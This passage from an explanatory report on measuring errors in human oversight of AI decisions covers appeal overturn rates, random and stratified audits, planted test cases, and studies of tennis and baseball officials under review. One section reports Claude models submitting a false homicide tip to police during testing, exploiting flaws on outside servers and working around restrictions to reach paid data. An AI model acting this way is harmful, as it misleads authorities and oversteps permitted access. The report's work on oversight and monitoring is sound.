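Forty of the wrongly rejected customers appeal, and so do 20 of the rightly rejected ones. The company reverses the 40 wrong rejections and upholds the other 20. Its overturn rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%, but the error rate is 10% among rejections and 2.8% among all decisions. The 180 wrongful approvals never appear among the appeals, because a customer who gets an undeserved refund has no reason to appeal.

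If e is the error rate among rejections, w the share of wrongly rejected people who appeal and r the share of rightly rejected people who appeal, and the company decides every appeal correctly, then

overturn rate = ew / [ew + (1 − e)r]

In this example, 10% of rejections are wrong (e), and 40% of wrongly rejected customers (w) and 2.2% of rightly rejected customers (r) appeal. If every rejected customer appealed, the overturn rate would fall from 67% to 10%, even though the first decisions would be the same. If the company made its appeal form so tedious that only 20 wrongly rejected and two rightly rejected customers finished it, the rate would rise to 91%. A manager judged on keeping the overturn rate low could reduce it by inviting hopeless appeals or by telling the second reviewers to reverse fewer decisions.

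American health insurance is a rare case where appeals can be compared with a random audit. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the public insurance for older people, and they often require a doctor to get approval before a treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that patients or their doctors appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, and that insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials they reconsidered. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), federal auditors at the HHS Office of Inspector General took a random sample of denials by 15 of the largest insurers from one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules.

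Both figures can be right. Reversals on appeal amounted to about 6% of all denials, so even if every one corrected a mistake, appeals would have caught fewer than half of the wrong denials. The comparison is inexact because the audit covered only one week and some insurers. KFF also points out that an insurer may reverse a denial because the first request lacked a document, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the reviewer misjudged the original request.

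Comparing insurers by their overturn rates would be even riskier. In 2024 the rate was 95.5% at Centene and 51.0% at Kaiser, but Kaiser's members appealed only 1.6% of denials. Some of the difference could come from who appealed and how each insurer handled appeals, so the rates alone don't show how much of it comes from the quality of the first decisions.

### Auditing approvals at random

A *random audit* is a second review of decisions chosen at random rather than because someone complained. To estimate how many of its 9,000 approvals were wrong, the refund company could pick 300 at random and have someone check each against the receipts and delivery records. Suppose the auditors find errors in six of the 300, or 2%.

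Another 300 approvals might have contained three errors or ten, so the company needs a range. With p as the share of errors in the sample, n as the sample size and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% range of

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For six errors in 300, the range is about 0.9% to 4.3%, or roughly 80 to 390 wrongful approvals among the 9,000. This range is wide, but the company could not get any estimate from the appeals. If each check takes ten minutes, the audit takes 50 hours. Checking 1,200 approvals would take 200 hours and, if the share of errors stayed the same, narrow the range to about 1.3% to 3.0%.

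After 300 checks that found no errors, the company could rule out an error rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but there could still be 90 wrongful approvals.

The rejections need their own sample, because 60 of the 100 wrongly rejected customers never appealed. The Medicare audit covered only denials, so it provides no data on requests that insurers wrongly approved. Insurers had denied just 5% of requests the year before.

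An audit can also uncover a cause of errors that affects cases outside the sample. When the Medicare auditors asked one insurer about a denied $108 claim for physical therapy, the insurer discovered that its software had misrouted the claim. It told the auditors that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

### Checking risky decisions more often

Simple random sampling often misses rare but serious errors. If nine of the 9,000 approvals were very large payments to fraudsters, a random sample of 300 would have about a 26% chance of including any of them. The company can improve its chances by sampling risky approvals at a higher rate, but it then has to correct for this when it estimates the overall error rate.

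The Medicare auditors sampled unevenly for a different reason, to avoid overwhelming the busiest insurers with requests for files. They sampled 50 of the 5,177 denials from the two insurers that issued the most, and 120 of the 2,514 from the nine that issued the fewest. Each sampled denial therefore represented about 104 denials in the first group and about 21 in the second. A simple average of the sample would have given the second group far too much weight.

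Suppose 900 of the approved refunds were above €500 and 90 of these were wrong. The other 8,100 were smaller, and 90 of these were also wrong. Auditors check 150 from each group and find 15 errors among the large refunds and two among the small ones.

| Refunds | Approvals | Checked | Errors found | Each check stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above €500 | 900 | 150 | 15 | 6 approvals | 90 |
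| €500 or less | 8,100 | 150 | 2 | 54 approvals | 108 |

Reweighting gives 198 errors out of 9,000, or 2.2%. The unweighted rate would be 17 out of 300, or 5.7%, which is too high by a factor of about 2.6.

With the uneven sample, the auditors find 17 wrongful approvals instead of six and learn that large refunds are wrongly approved much more often than small ones, but their estimate of the overall rate is no more precise than with the plain sample. If they skewed the sample further, to 250 large refunds and only 50 small ones, the margin of error on the overall rate would grow by about two-thirds, because each small refund checked would have to represent 162 small refunds.

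The company should always check some of the small refunds, because its judgment of risk may be wrong. Whoever wrote the customer-deletion policy presumably thought deleting dormant accounts was safe.

### When auditors disagree or make mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the auditors are always right. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over benefits for US veterans, shows what can happen when they are too lenient. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues studied nearly 600,000 of its cases in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*. During the period they studied, staff attorneys reviewed a random 5–10% of the judges' draft decisions and sent back those in which they found legal errors.

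The Board used this review to report that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. But when veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of error, a court reversed or sent back three-quarters of them, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers. Because that figure covers only decisions that veterans chose to appeal, a better comparison uses decisions that both the attorneys and the court reviewed. Among those, the attorneys found defective reasoning only one-sixth as often as the court did.

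The court may have been stricter than it needed to be, and a badly reasoned decision can still reach the right result. But the Board had a reason to prefer lenient auditors, because it cited the accuracy rate in its annual reports and to Congress. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, also found that the Board hadn't fully assessed the causes of its common errors. A company should have its review decisions audited by someone who doesn't benefit from a good score.

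Auditors can also disagree in good faith. In the Medicare audit, one physician first judged whether a denied treatment was medically necessary. If that physician was sure it wasn't, the denial counted as correct without further review. If the physician thought it was necessary or wanted advice, three physicians discussed the case and had to agree before the auditors counted the treatment as necessary. This procedure protects insurers from false accusations, but it probably makes the 13% an underestimate, because the first physician's mistakes were less likely to be reviewed when they favored the insurer.

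A more even-handed method is to have two auditors judge some of the same cases without seeing each other's answers, and to send every disagreement to a third. Some disagreements will come from an unclear rule. The Medicare auditors found that an insurer had used its own extra criteria to deny treatments that the auditors' physicians considered necessary, and the official guidance was too vague to settle whether those criteria were allowed. The auditors recommended clearer guidance, because more auditors wouldn't have helped.

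When nobody can tell whether some decisions were right, the company should report the error rate as a range. If auditors find six of 300 approvals wrong and can't decide about another nine, the error rate in the sample is between 2% and 5%. Dropping the nine would hide this uncertainty and could understate the error rate, since hard cases may well contain more errors than easy ones.

If the company knows how often its auditors are wrong, it can correct the estimate. Let e now be the true error rate among approvals, s the share of wrong approvals that auditors catch, and f the share of right approvals that they mistakenly call wrong. The auditors will report an error rate of

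q = es + (1 − e)f

so the true rate is

e = (q − f) / (s − f)

If auditors report that 2% of approvals are wrong, and they catch 80% of the wrong approvals (s) and wrongly fault 1% of the right ones (f), the true error rate is about 1.3%. If they report the same 2% but catch only half of the wrong approvals and never fault a right one, the true rate is 4%. When errors are rare, even a small f can greatly inflate the reported rate, since 1% of 8,820 correct approvals is 88 cases. To measure s and f, the company has to give auditors some cases whose answers it already knows.

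### Planted test cases

It can test reviewers in the same way, by planting cases among their real work, as Anthropic did with its fake dangerous commands.

The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which a tester gives deliberately misleading information to reviewers who disagree with the AI. Its guidance gives no procedure, but a tester could, for example, answer a reviewer's correct objection with a false argument and see whether the reviewer gives in. This would miss reviewers who never object, so a company also needs cases where the AI's recommendation is wrong from the start.

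Suppose the refund company plants 90 requests with forged receipts, the agent recommends paying them all, and reviewers reject 75. Their catch rate is 83%. An audit of the real rejections has shown that about 900 were right. If reviewers catch real bad refunds at the same rate as planted ones, then the number they let through is

900 × 15 / 75 = 180

This estimate matches the true number of wrongful approvals in the example, even though nobody has audited an approval. It depends heavily on how realistic the forgeries are. If real fraud is harder to spot than the forgeries, and reviewers catch only 70% of the real cases, about 386 bad refunds got through. The company can compare the estimate with the random audit of approvals. A large gap would suggest that the planted cases are too easy or too hard to spot.

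The payment system has to block payment on planted cases even if a reviewer approves them, and the company should keep these cases out of its training data and ordinary statistics. Some should be sound requests, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. They should also arrive at different points in a shift, since Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands late in a session. It seems fair to tell reviewers that tests happen without telling them when. If reviewers can recognise a test, it will show only how well they perform when they know someone is watching.

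### What override rates and review times show

Many companies will find it easier to count how often reviewers reject the AI's proposals. In the refund example, this override rate is 10%. A reviewer who rejected one request in ten at random would have the same rate, but would stop only about 108 of the 1,080 bad refunds, compared with the 900 that the real reviewers stopped. The random reviewer would also refuse about 892 customers who deserved their money.

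An override rate is more useful for noticing change. If it drops from 10% to 4% in the week after a model update, the new model may make fewer mistakes, or its wrong decisions may come with more persuasive explanations. Auditing a sample from that week would help show which. Differences between reviewers are also worth investigating, but only if the software assigns cases at random. Otherwise, the reviewer with the highest override rate may just be getting the difficult cases.

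Very short review times can show that a proper review was impossible. The judges studied by Ho and colleagues had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, and a typical case had thousands of pages of exhibits. In a 40-hour week, that leaves at most 96 minutes per case, so a judge would have to read more than 20 pages a minute to finish a 2,000-page file. Unless staff had read the file for them, the judges must have skipped most of it. One judge told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." The ICO asks organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, and timing data can help check whether they do.

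Longer times are harder to interpret, but planted cases can help. If reviewers catch 85% of planted forged receipts when they spend over a minute and 30% when they spend under 20 seconds, the company has a reason to audit its fastest approvals more heavily. It shouldn't conclude that forcing everyone to wait a minute would raise the catch rate, because the slower reviewers may also be the more careful ones.

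### Mistakes that surface late

Every estimate so far assumes that an auditor can recognise a mistake at the time of the audit. In October 2026, Anthropic reported unintended actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites. One of these actions had gone unnoticed for more than two months.

Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip the model submitted on 18 July through a police form about an unsolved murder. In it, the model claimed to recall seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer.

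Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The spam filter probably prevented any harm to the case, but the police called the delay "unacceptable".

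This was an automated test, so the tip isn't a reviewer's error, but reviewers' errors can go unnoticed in the same way. The police hadn't noticed the tip, so they couldn't complain about it, and an appeals process would have found nothing. An error count for July drawn up at the end of August would also have left it out. Anthropic found it only because it had kept the logs and they were later searched.

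An auditor who read the logs might still have missed the problem. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". An auditor who checked the run only against those instructions could have passed it, just as one who applied version 3 of the deletion policy would have passed the deletion of 1,200 customers. Auditors should therefore also ask whether the result was acceptable, even if the rules allowed it.

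The report also describes models that exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach paid data. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Planting cases would be a good way to test that, because Anthropic would know how many the monitors should have caught.

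A company can partly correct for mistakes that surface late. Suppose its past records show that 40% of the errors it eventually found were found within 30 days. If it knows of four errors a month after a batch of decisions, it should expect about ten in total. This works only if errors are found as quickly as they used to be, and it leaves out errors that nobody discovers. The company should also date every error rate it publishes and revise the rate later. In the customer-records case, a report written in October on September's decisions would probably have counted R-07's approval as correct.

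## How the prospect of being overruled changes the first decision

Appeals and audits correct mistakes after the fact. They may also change how reviewers make the first decision, when those reviewers know that someone could overrule them.

The prospect of being overruled could plausibly make reviewers more careful, because a reversal is embarrassing, or less careful, because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. They may also take as much care as before but lean towards whichever kind of mistake is less likely to be held against them. In signal-detection terms, a change in care affects d′, the reviewer's ability to tell good cases from bad, while leaning towards one kind of mistake changes c, the threshold for rejecting. A company could easily miss this shift in threshold, because the total number of mistakes may hardly change even as more harmful mistakes replace less harmful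 ones.

### The case for more care

*The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models a judge or other adjudicator who would like to depart from the right decision. Suppose the right award in a dispute is €10,000, an appeal costs each side €1,000, and the appeals court always finds the right award. The adjudicator favours the claimant and would like to award €15,000, but the other side would appeal because spending €1,000 would save it €5,000. The adjudicator therefore awards €11,000, the most that would not provoke an appeal. In general, if D is the right decision and g is the cost of an appeal to each side, the adjudicator stays between D − g and D + g.

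In this simple version, the threat of appeal works without anyone appealing, so it costs nothing. Random audits deter bad decisions only if someone carries them out and pays for them, even when the decisions turn out to be good. Real adjudicators can't predict exactly who will appeal. Shavell shows that some appeals then take place, that a harsher penalty for being reversed brings decisions closer to the right one, and that the process can cost more than it is worth.

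The threat is much weaker when only one side can appeal. If only the claimant could appeal, the adjudicator could safely award €15,000, because the claimant would have no complaint. Shavell's examples are promotions within a firm and claims for disability and other benefits before the US Social Security Administration. Many AI review decisions have the same structure. Nobody appeals an undeserved refund, for example, so the threat of appeal deters reviewers from wrongly rejecting requests but not from wrongly approving them.

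The prospect of an appeal also encourages people to make the decision they expect the appeals body to make, which may be wrong. In Shavell's model, an adjudicator who is unsure how the appeals court would rule tries to match the court's expected decision. If everyone knows that a company's appeals team is lenient, the company's reviewers have a reason to be lenient too.

### The case for less care

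Feess and Sarel (2015), in *Judicial effort and the appeal system*, compare a judge to someone typing on a phone with auto-correct. Because the phone fixes most spelling mistakes, the person has less reason to type carefully. But each correction makes a loud noise that the boss can hear, which is a reason to avoid mistakes.

*Does the Appeals Process Reduce the Occurrence of Legal Errors?* (Chopard, Fain and Roussey, 2018) shows that the prospect of appeal can make judges less careful when they care more about legal errors than about their own reputations. A judge who cares only about the final outcome loses nothing if an appeals court fixes the mistake, whereas a judge who cares about reputation still suffers from the reversal. The finding also depends on other conditions, such as few potential offenders having much to gain from breaking the law, so it shows that this can happen, not that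 it usually does.

Feess and Sarel argue that how the prospect of an appeal affects a judge's work depends on whether that work also helps the appeals court. Suppose an extra hour on each case would raise a judge's accuracy from 80% to 90%. Without appeals, the extra hours would prevent ten wrong results in every 100 cases. If the appeals court started from scratch and was right 95% of the time regardless of the judge's work, they would prevent five when half the cases were appealed and none when all were. But if the appeals court relied on the judge's findings, and the extra hour raised its accuracy from 85% to 95%, the extra hours would prevent ten wrong results even when every case was appealed.

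This leads them to expect trial judges to put in less effort in civil-law countries, where appeals courts reconsider the whole case, than in common-law countries, where appeals courts rely on the facts the trial court gathered. The decision record in AI oversight serves a similar purpose to the trial court's facts. A reviewer who knows that an appeal will be decided largely on the record has more reason to check the facts and write them down.

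The later version, *Judicial Effort and the Appeals System* (Feess and Sarel, 2018), adds a laboratory experiment. Participants made more effort when a reversal did more damage to their reputation, when the judge's effort was linked to the appeals court's accuracy, and when they cared more about other people. This suggests that whether appeals make people careful depends partly on how the appeals are designed.

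### What judges do

Evidence from real courts is harder to interpret because researchers can't observe effort directly. They use stand-ins such as the number of citations in a judgment, or they interview or survey judges. Feess and Sarel's draft describes the results as diverse. Some researchers found that judges anticipate the appeals court and try to avoid reversals, to protect their political views or reduce their workload. Others found that the damage a reversal does to a judge's reputation may be too small to matter, or that judges have trouble predicting which cases people will appeal.

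In *Do Judges React to the Probability of Appellate Review?*, Berlemann and Christmann (2016) studied a German trial court where easily observable facts about a case predicted whether someone would appeal. Judges put in less effort when an appeal was unlikely, even after the researchers controlled for how complex the case was. The controls may have missed some ways in which those cases were simpler. But if the finding is right, reviewers in AI oversight may put less effort into avoiding wrongful approvals, because they can be nearly certain that nobody will appeal them.

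The best causal evidence comes from Norway, where trial judges and appeal panels both receive cases at random and some panels reverse more often than others. In *Feedback and Learning*, Bhuller and Sigstad (2025) used this to show that when an appeals court reversed a trial judge's sentence, the judge's later sentences moved in the same direction. For example, a judge became less likely to impose prison after an appeals court replaced a prison sentence with something milder. Judges with weaker prior views changed more. On average, judges overreacted compared with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how far new evidence should shift a belief.

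Overreaction is a particular problem when the feedback comes from one side. If only rejected users appeal, reviewers learn only about the cases where they were too strict. A reviewer who already approves too much will get the same feedback and may approve even more. An organisation that passes reversals on to its reviewers should therefore also show them the wrongful approvals that its audits find.

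### Tennis officials under review

In 2006, professional tennis tournaments began letting players challenge officials' calls. Officials still decided first whether a ball had landed in or out. If a player challenged, a large stadium screen showed where the ball had landed according to Hawk-Eye, a system of linked cameras, and wrong calls were publicly overturned.

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) studied 698 men's tennis matches played between 2005 and 2008. Players could challenge calls in 589 of them. In the other 109, Hawk-Eye recorded where each ball landed, but players couldn't use it to overturn a call. The researchers therefore knew the correct call both with and without review, which is rare in studies of human decisions. They worked out the officials' original calls from the challenge records and from how each point continued, and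 checked their method against video.

An "in" call lets play continue, much like an approval, and an "out" call stops it, much like a rejection. When their calls could be reviewed, officials called more close balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

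Either change alone could be due to chance (p = 0.052 and p = 0.256). The evidence for a shift between the two errors is stronger, because the increase just outside the line exceeded the average change in the first 40 mm inside it by 14.5 points (p = 0.034). When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, this gap fell to 10.2 points and was no longer significant.

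There was no evidence that officials became careless when their calls could be reviewed. Within 100 mm of the line, the overall error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference that could easily be chance. It fell by 2.3 percentage points on shots other than serves, where the ball is slower and paying closer attention may help more. But on serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points, an increase that an average over all calls would have hidden.

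### Why officials might avoid "out" calls

Reversing a mistaken "in" call is usually simple, since the ball was out and the player who challenged wins the point. Reversing a mistaken "out" call is harder because the call has already stopped the rally. The chair umpire has to judge whether the player facing the shot could have returned it, and then either award the point or have it replayed. Players can dispute that ruling too, and a replay doesn't put them back in the positions they were in when the call interrupted them.

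Almog and colleagues think officials may have called more balls in to avoid messy reversals of "out" calls. Within 100 mm of the line, review corrected 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls and only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls, so officials moved towards the error that was corrected more often. If they had minded both errors equally before review was introduced, having an "out" call reversed must have bothered them at least 1.6 times as much as having an "in" call reversed (33.8 / 21.6) to produce this shift.

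Evidence from within matches gives this explanation some support. After a public reversal, officials' later close calls shifted away from the mistake they had just made, and each reversal of an "out" call had an effect 8.9 points larger than a reversal of an "in" call. However, some of that shift might follow any challenge, even one the official wins. When the researchers compared reversals with challenges in which the same type of call was upheld, the difference between "out" and "in" reversals shrank to 4.9 points and could have been due to chance.

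Officials may also simply have learned from Hawk-Eye that they had been calling too many balls out. Without review, they made 8.3 mistaken "out" calls and 5.6 mistaken "in" calls per 100 balls close to the line. With review, the numbers were 6.3 and 6.2. If officials had learned, the more even split would reflect better judgement. A leading official at the time told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in, but the study can't separate learning from a wish to avoid awkward reversals.

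### When the new mix of errors makes review worth less

A tournament deciding whether to buy Hawk-Eye might assume that officials would carry on as before and the system would correct some of their mistakes. Almog and colleagues compared that assumption with officials' actual calls on balls within 100 mm of the line.

| Mistakes per 100 calls | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
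| Without review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.89 |
| With review, before corrections | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.46 |
| With review, after corrections | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

Applying the same correction rates to the officials' old mistakes would have left 10.20 errors, but the actual figure was 9.02. If all errors are equally bad and corrections cost nothing, review was worth about 32% more than the buyer would have expected.

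Review is worth less than the buyer forecast if a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call. This is because the officials' response left about 0.39 more mistaken "in" calls per 100 than forecast, and 1.57 fewer mistaken "out" calls (1.57 / 0.39 is about 4). If a mistaken "in" call does ten times as much harm, review is worth about 11% less than forecast, although it still does more good than harm before counting the price of the system.

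In AI oversight, it is common for one type of error to do ten times as much harm as the other, a ratio that would be unrealistic in tennis. Wrongly approving the deletion of customer records, for example, can do far more harm than wrongly blocking it. If reviewers approve more actions because their own decisions may be reviewed, a company could make fewer errors in total and still lose more than it expected.

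If repairing a mistake is as bad as leaving it uncorrected, corrections bring no benefit. The only benefit of review in the tennis data would then be that officials initially made 1.4 fewer mistakes per 100 calls. A company that can reverse its decisions but can't undo their effects is in a similar position.

### Baseball's challenge system

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it didn't. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call, and a camera system makes the final decision. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

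*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) counted 8,447 challenges in 1,974 games up to 24 August. The system overturned 53.6% of the challenged calls. Like the overturn rates in the previous section, this rate is a poor measure of how often umpires are wrong, because players choose what to challenge. Even when a call was wrong by one to three inches and the team still had a challenge left, batters challenged only about 19–30% of wrongly called strikes, and pitchers and catchers about 31–65% of wrongly called balls.

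The researchers separated where umpires placed the edge of the zone from how sharply they distinguished pitches on either side of it, which is close to the distinction between c and d′. In 2026 the edge moved further inwards than the trend since 2015 predicted, so umpires called fewer strikes on pitches near it. Sharpness stayed on its earlier trend. As in tennis, the clearest change was in which call officials favoured, and there was no sign that umpires had stopped paying attention.

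The comparison has a serious flaw, though, because the league changed the strike zone at the same time. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) describes how the league spent seven years working out what the cameras should enforce. The rulebook zone is three-dimensional and depends on the batter's stance. The automated zone is a flat rectangle over the middle of the plate, running from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. Umpires who called fewer strikes in 2026 may have feared being overruled, or may have been learning the new zone. Every umpire got the new zone and the challenges together, so no group got only one of them.

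A simple fear of having their errors exposed also does not explain well why umpires called fewer strikes. Players challenged wrongly called balls more often than wrongly called strikes, so an umpire who wanted to avoid challenges should have called more strikes. The new strike zone may have outweighed the pressure from challenges. *Avoiding Being Caught* (2026), another study of the same season that Almog and colleagues cite, found that uneven pressure from challenges can shift umpires' thresholds within a game.

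Lee and colleagues also looked at how umpires' calls changed after a particular reversal. The new zone can't explain these changes as easily. When the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger zone for the rest of the game, mostly at the edge near the overturned pitch. After a strike became a ball, the zone seemed to shrink, but this could have been chance. They detected neither change at the start of the umpire's next game, although their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect.

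Before 2026, umpires generally gave a smaller strike zone to batters often selected for the league's All-Star game, which helped those batters. Encouragingly, this difference narrowed in 2026. The prospect of a public correction may have made umpires less deferential to stars, though a more exact definition of the zone may also have left less room for favouritism.

### A model of the lean

A simple model shows how strongly unequal exposure could affect an AI reviewer. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It extends the earlier calculation about written reasons, in which a self-interested reviewer weighed the trouble to expect from each kind of mistake. That trouble is now q·c, where q is the chance that the mistake comes to light and c is what it then costs the reviewer, with A for wrongful approvals and R for wrongful rejections. (This c is a cost, unlike the signal-detection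 criterion.) If p is the chance that an action is harmful, the reviewer approves when

p < qR·cR / (qR·cR + qA·cA)

Suppose that a wrongful approval causes the reviewer ten times as much trouble as a wrongful rejection if it is discovered, so cA = 10 and cR = 1. If both mistakes are equally likely to be discovered, the reviewer approves only actions with less than a 9% chance of harm. Now suppose that 40% of wrongful rejections are discovered, because users complain, but only 2% of wrongful approvals are. The threshold rises to 67%, so the reviewer would approve an action that was as likely as not to be harmful.

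| Situation | Wrongful rejections exposed | Wrongful approvals exposed | Reviewer approves below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | 40% | 40% | 9% chance of harm |
| Mostly rejected users complain | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| The company makes appeals easier | 80% | 2% | 80% |
| Audits uncover more wrongful approvals | 40% | 12% | 25% |

In the model's third row, making it easier for rejected users to appeal is fair to them and corrects more mistakes, but it also makes reviewers approve more harmful actions. Pairing appeals with random audits of approvals, as in the fourth row, could remedy this. The company could instead punish wrongful approvals more harshly, but if only 2% of them are exposed, the penalty would have to be 20 times as large to bring the threshold back to 9%. A few unlucky reviewers would be punished severely for mistakes that their colleagues also made, and all reviewers would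 have a stronger reason to hide their mistakes.

Most reviewers also care about mistakes that nobody discovers. Suppose such a mistake bothers a reviewer a tenth as much as one that comes to light. Even this small concern lowers the threshold from 67% to about 28%, though that is still three times the threshold under equal exposure.

The model also assumes that reviewers know how likely each mistake is to be discovered. They probably learn this from experience, but they hear about some mistakes more often than others. A reviewer who has dealt with dozens of complaints about refusals and none about approvals may conclude that their approvals are fine.

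### How far sport carries over

In tennis and baseball, every close call has a loser who saw it happen and can challenge it on the spot. Even so, review in tennis corrected about a third of one type of mistake and a fifth of the other. That gap could be far larger for people reviewing an AI's work, because wrongful approvals so rarely draw complaints. Their bias toward one type of mistake could therefore be stronger than it was in tennis.

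The reassuring result about carelessness is less likely to apply to AI oversight. A line judge has little to do except watch the line and can't save much effort by watching it badly, whereas a reviewer can save a lot by not opening the list of 1,200 customers. Reviewers also work without a crowd, so a reversal in a company's log may embarrass them much less than a reversal on a stadium screen embarrasses a line judge.

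Reviewers also get feedback more slowly than baseball umpires. The umpires learned within seconds that they were wrong, and any detectable effect was still gone by the next game. R-07 learned about the customer deletion after three months. A single correction that late seems unlikely to change how a reviewer decides in the long run.

Almog and colleagues add that Hawk-Eye is nearly perfect, so umpires have little room to argue with it. But when someone overrules a person reviewing an AI's work, the correction is often another judgement call, and the reviewer may reasonably think it is mistaken and ignore it. Workers who dislike being corrected may also leave. The researchers say this didn't happen among tennis umpires but could happen elsewhere.

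The direction of the lean may also differ. In tennis, stopping play was messier to reverse than letting it continue. With AI agents, approvals are often messier to reverse, because a company can reverse a refusal by letting the agent go ahead a day later, while reversing an approved deletion means restoring data and apologising to customers. A reviewer who dreads that mess will refuse more, but one who mainly hears complaints about refusals will approve more. For account suspensions, both pressures favour leniency, since a wrongly suspended user complains and has to be compensated, while a user who should have been suspended stays quiet.

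Psychologists have also studied people who can reverse their own choices, though this work is even further from AI oversight. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) had photography students choose one of their prints to keep. Those who could still exchange it liked their print less than those whose choice was final. Bullens, van Harreveld and Förster (2011), in *Keeping One's Options Open*, found that reversible choices left people with less working memory for other things, apparently because they kept thinking about the choice. Both studies concern personal choices, where the question is whether people are happy with what they picked. They offer at most a hint that a reviewer with many decisions still open might find it harder to concentrate on the next one.

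A company can find out how its own reviewers respond to the prospect of appeals if it plans the test before introducing them. It could introduce appeals in half of its teams first, chosen at random, to get the comparison group that baseball lacked. It would give all the teams planted cases, some harmful and some harmless, before and after the change. It should then count wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections separately and weight each by the harm it does. If the teams with appeals start approving more of the harmful cases, the company should audit more approvals before it extends appeals to the other teams.

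## Whether a second reviewer makes the first one less careful

After the customer-records mistake, the company might require two people to approve every large deletion. R-07 would check the agent's request first, and then R-12 would. But each might skip opening the list, R-07 because R-12 is going to open it and R-12 because R-07 presumably has. Psychologists call this *social loafing*, which means putting less effort into a task in a team than one would alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) mentions experiments in which people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when they did it with others.

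### How much a second check can add

Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, so that an action the first reviewer misses is no harder than usual for the second, the pair misses 10% of 10%, or 1%. In general, if m is the share of harmful actions that the first reviewer misses, and k is the share of those that the second reviewer misses too, then

joint miss rate = m × k

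If the first reviewer misses 100 of 1,000 harmful actions and the second misses 73% of those, the pair misses 73 actions, or 7.3%.

| | Second reviewer catches | Second reviewer misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer catches | 873 | 27 | 900 |
| First reviewer misses | 27 | 73 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The second reviewer still catches 90% of harmful actions, so nothing in their individual record looks wrong, but the two reviewers mostly miss the same ones.

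This can happen even when both reviewers work hard. If R-07 and R-12 both apply version 3 of the deletion policy, they will both pass the customers who order through another system. They may also rely on the same description from the agent, or have had the same training.

Comparing the reviewers' answers won't reveal how much their misses overlap. The second reviewer caught 873 of the 900 harmful actions that the first one caught, or 97%. A company that assumed the reviewers' errors were independent would conclude that the second reviewer catches 97% of all harmful actions, and would estimate the total at about 928. Since the pair caught 927 between them, the company would think they had missed only one, when they had actually missed 73. Planted cases, which the company already knows are harmful, would expose the error.

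When the reviewers' errors overlap, a smaller drop in the first reviewer's care is enough to cancel the benefit of adding a second. If their errors were independent, the pair would do better than one careful reviewer as long as the first reviewer caught anything at all. With the overlap above, the pair misses 10%, the same as one careful person alone, once the first reviewer's miss rate rises from 10% to 13.7%. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because careless mistakes are probably easier for the second reviewer to catch.

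### Laboratory tests of the four-eyes principle

The *four-eyes principle* is the rule that two people must check something important. Cymek tested it in two experiments where people searched for the letter E in noisy images made to resemble mammograms. One image in ten contained at least one E.

The first experiment had 60 participants. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two. Neither inspector saw the other's marks. There was no sign of loafing in either position. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two people working independently at the solo rate. But the partners were fictional. Cymek combined the results of separate people afterwards, so they could not influence each other as colleagues would.

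In the second experiment, with 57 participants, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were scripted. They were correct for the first three-quarters of the session and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between the first and second inspectors was statistically significant. The second inspectors found 34% of the nine unmarked targets and people working alone found 36%, so the study detected no harm from the quicker search.

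The first inspectors didn't slack off in either experiment. When they knew a colleague would see their marks, they spent a little longer than people working alone, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.072).

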